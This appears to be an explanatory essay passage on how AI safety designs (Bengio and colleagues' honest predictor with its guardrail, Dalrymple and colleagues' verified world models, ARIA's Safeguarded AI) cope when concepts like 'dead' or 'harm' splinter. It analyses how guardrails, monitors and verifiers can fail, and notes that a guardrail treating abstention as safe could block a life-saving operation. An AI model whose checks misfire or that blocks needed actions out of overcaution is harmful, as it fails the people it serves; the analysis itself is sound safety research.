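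Theories also get less weight if they take too much computation to use. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but a system with limited computing power can only approximate their predictions poorly, so it underestimates how well they explain the data. It will therefore give more weight to chemistry for large molecules and to biology for organisms, although these theories are approximate and valid only within certain domains.

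The variables will plausibly resemble human ones, since people, like these systems, have limited computing power. But approximate variables that are easy to compute are also the kind that splinter. Newtonian mass is easier to calculate with than its relativistic successors and works just as well for slow bodies, so training on slow bodies would favor it.

According to the 2025 paper, many of the inference machine's quick judgements would probably remain opaque, like those of a physicist who can tell how water will flow without working through the equations. Users could ask for more detailed explanations.

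### Sentences as variables

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined the variables precisely in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Each variable is either true or false, and its name is a sentence, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The sentence can state that Yoshua prefers red, but it can't be "Red is the best color", because that expresses a preference.

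Before training, a step called contextualisation turns every source into sentences of this kind. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems become statements of fact. Almost everything else becomes a record of what was said, with its source and date. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record contains only the fact that the society made the claim. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, to which the system can assign a very low probability.

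A network called the Predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over these variables. Another network, the Explainer, proposes latent sentences that might help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. The Explainer can propose any latent sentences, but for every reported claim x it must include the latent variable "x is true".

Suppose half of the shelter's animals are cats and half are dogs, and previous owners write "cat" on the forms of 95% of cats and 5% of dogs. One form that says "cat" gives "This animal is a cat" a probability of 0.95, and a second, independent form that says the same raises it to about 0.997. The Predictor never observes the species directly but must estimate it to explain the forms. A system trained only to continue text could learn what owners write without separating it from what is true.

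### What gives a sentence its meaning

Bengio and colleagues expect the evidence, rather than a sentence's wording, to determine what the latent variable means, because the variable has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements, logical consequences and reports by many authors. The name therefore matters more than a label in a Bayesian network, because replacing "cat" with "Tuesday" in a latent sentence would disconnect it from all the reports that mention cats.

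The argument also assumes that facts will usually be central to the best explanations of what people say. One fact can explain many reports. If ten people each report whether an animal is a cat, a table of every combination of answers needs 1,023 free probabilities, while a model in which the answers depend only on whether the animal is a cat needs 21.

However, "This animal looks like a cat" could explain the same ten reports using 21 probabilities. Only that sentence is true of the robot cat, which ten people might all describe as a cat. Translating or paraphrasing their reports would not reveal the mistake, but an X-ray would. Anchoring is therefore strongest where instruments record things that people can't see. The choice between the two sentences is another case of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, which Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly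 mitigated. One reason is that the network might contain beliefs that it never outputs as sentences.

The design also assumes that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning it never confidently excludes the intended reading of a sentence unless the data rule that reading out. In many subjects the training data will contain only reports, so the system has to learn the distinction between "someone said x" and "x is true" from other subjects and apply it there. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because sentences get their meanings from their parts and because existing language models handle meaning well. They concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a latent variable refers to the right thing.

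The design also makes demands on the world and the model:

- At least one correct causal model must be expressible, which excludes misspecification by assumption. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that their models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length.
- Every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable, as it would if the laws of nature stay the same.

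The requirement that mechanisms stay constant is hard to meet, as China's COVID-19 figures illustrate. The process that turned infections into recorded cases changed whenever officials changed the definition of a case. A model could meet the requirement by treating "doctors apply the current definition" as the constant mechanism, but only if the Explainer came up with a variable for the definition.

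If the evidence anchors a variable only weakly, the Predictor should be uncertain or abstain. Neural networks don't do this automatically. The digit readers that confused odd and even numbers were consistently wrong, but they had not been trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior.

Bengio and colleagues describe their claims about meaning as premises and recommend testing them in any real system, but leave that testing to future work. Researchers could check whether the system's answers stay the same when a question is rephrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "someone said x" from "x is true" in unfamiliar subjects. A variable that meant "looks like a cat" instead of "is a cat" could pass many of these tests, so researchers should also include cases where measurements contradict appearances.

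### When a sentence stops being clearly true or false

Bengio and colleagues don't report how the design would handle a splintered concept, so this account is inferred from its definitions. Suppose a Predictor has learned from medical records written before heart surgery existed, and a surgeon then stops a patient's heart for an hour and restarts it. The old use of "dead" doesn't determine whether "The patient was dead at 10:15" is true. But in the formal model, every possible world makes each sentence either true or false.

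The Predictor might give the sentence a probability of 0.5. It could give the same probability if it didn't know whether the heart had stopped, or if it had too little computing power to work out the answer. People can't tell from the number alone whether they should collect more data or decide how to extend the old word.

With more records, the Predictor might become confident. If doctors nearly always describe such patients as alive, a meaning based on the brain will explain the reports better, and the probability of "dead" will fall. People did eventually change the definition in this way. But the Predictor would have chosen this extension of the concept because the extension predicts what people write, and the meaning of any safety rule containing the word "dead" would change too, without anybody deciding that it should.

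Bengio and colleagues could reply that the old sentence was too vague to be a variable. Contextualisation could replace it with "The patient's heart was stopped at 10:15" and "The patient's brain had permanently stopped working at 10:15", each of which is either true or false. They already restrict their accuracy guarantees to claims with determinate truth values. This is a good answer once somebody has noticed the problem, but before heart surgery nobody had a reason to split the sentence. Contextualisation therefore has to handle open texture, and the paper lists requirements for it but gives no algorithm.

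A better reply is that the system doesn't have to choose a single interpretation. Its guardrail, a check that can block an answer or action, has two versions. The 2025 version estimates the probability that an action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation. The 2026 version divides the odds of harm if the system releases an answer by the odds if it abstains, and blocks the answer if the natural logarithm of that ratio is at least a threshold α.

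For example, let α be 1 and let the risk of harm be 0.001 if the system abstains. Releasing the answer adds no risk under one reading of a word, but raises the risk to 0.9 under another:

| Probability of the dangerous reading | Overall risk if released | Increase in the odds of harm | Logarithm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | about 100 times | 4.6 | Block |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | about 1.9 times | 0.64 | Release |

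The guardrail can therefore handle a splintered concept without settling its meaning, as long as the Predictor gives the dangerous interpretation enough weight. The semantic coverage assumption is meant to ensure this.

The paper treats abstaining as the safe option, but says that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. Heart surgery is one such situation, because a guardrail that counts a stopped heart as death could block a life-saving operation.

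Splintering also challenges the paper's main safety argument, which is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors and that nothing in training favours Predictors that make them. In one illustration, serious harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

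A single misunderstood word could cause all 10,000 errors. If the Predictor's concept of harm covers threats of suicide but not growing dependence on the chatbot, it will misjudge every reply that encourages dependence, even without a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic failure of meaning could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would usually conflict with paraphrases and logical consequences that the Predictor has learned. That is reasonable for words with a settled use, but a new case may have no established paraphrases that conflict with the error.

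### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe designs with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. The guarantee is always relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

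| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions left implicit in the training |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

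They place the Scientist AI approach at level 2, or at level 4 if its model passes further checks. They also suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs as world models, the method that Wong and colleagues later tested on sports stories. In one program from that test, the variable for inexperience ignored how much an athlete had practised. An expert audit would need to catch this kind of error.

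A proof from physics can leave the meaning of a word unsettled. Relativity allows exact definitions of both rest mass and relativistic mass, so an engineer could prove that either one is a sound abstraction and still not know which one the word "mass" in a goal refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

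The specification raises the problem of grounding more directly. At one level of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, it consists of logical formulas that use uninterpreted neural networks to connect human concepts with physical states. These networks are concept extractors, and the proof assumes they are correct, so it would not protect anyone from an error like that of the ambulance that classified pedestrians as red lights. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that "harm" is vague, and that easily measured substitutes for it may stop matching people's judgements once an AI optimises for them.

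Several proposals would make safety designs rely less on concepts that are hard to define. Engineers can specify how a whole system must behave, for instance that a car never collides with anything, without defining what it means to recognise an object correctly. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the world model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe under all of them. This avoids having to infer a person's intentions, but it protects only against behaviours in the set.

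The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.90 after 100 steps but only 0.37 after 1,000. The formula is useful when engineers can estimate ε from past errors, as they might for a sensor. It is much less useful for splintering, because there may be no past errors to estimate from until features that used to occur together separate.

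Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars have monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. Like the conflict measure, such a monitor could detect a town full of white cats but miss the robot cat.

### Whether the problem has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that designs of this kind move the problem without solving it. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Both points are correct, since explicit assumptions give critics something definite to check but may still be false.

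The seriousness of the objection depends on what engineers want to prove. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* suggests that proving arbitrary DNA safe would require simulating entire human bodies, with their estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. A reader called this a straw man because the proposal it criticised was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues list one such question, whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. An exact list of forbidden sequences has a clear meaning that won't splinter, but the broader concept "dangerous DNA" can splinter, for example if somebody designs a harmful sequence that isn't on the list.

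### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports work on these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme first aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the programme would broaden its general tools for modelling and proof instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them.

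In the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, explains that the change came because AI had advanced faster than expected and an international agreement to use such safeguards had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity its main focus. In a later version of the page, ARIA invites teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will then try to break each system.

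None of ARIA's stated reasons concerns grounding, so the change is not evidence that explicit world models fail. But it moves the work to an area where grounding is easier, because a variable in a program refers to what the code makes it refer to, much as SHRDLU's "block" referred to a virtual block. Proofs have a good record in this area. Ammann reports that verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

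But even software depends on the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be valid and the software's variables correctly defined, but the model, like MYCIN's, had left out something that mattered.

Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over finding proofs, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For scientific models, such as epidemic and climate models, Ammann suggests the programme may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. This would catch contradictions between parts of a model, but a consistent model can still have badly grounded variables. For example, an epidemic model could pass every consistency check even if the definition of a case had changed.

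Experiments could at least measure how well a model's variables fit a particular environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI systems learn simplified world models and researchers can measure how far these differ from the environment, which is called the abstraction error. The paper proposes that agents build a symbolic model as they learn and correct it when they detect deviations from what people specified. A small abstraction error would be good evidence of grounding in the environment where researchers measured it, but they would have to measure it again in a new one.
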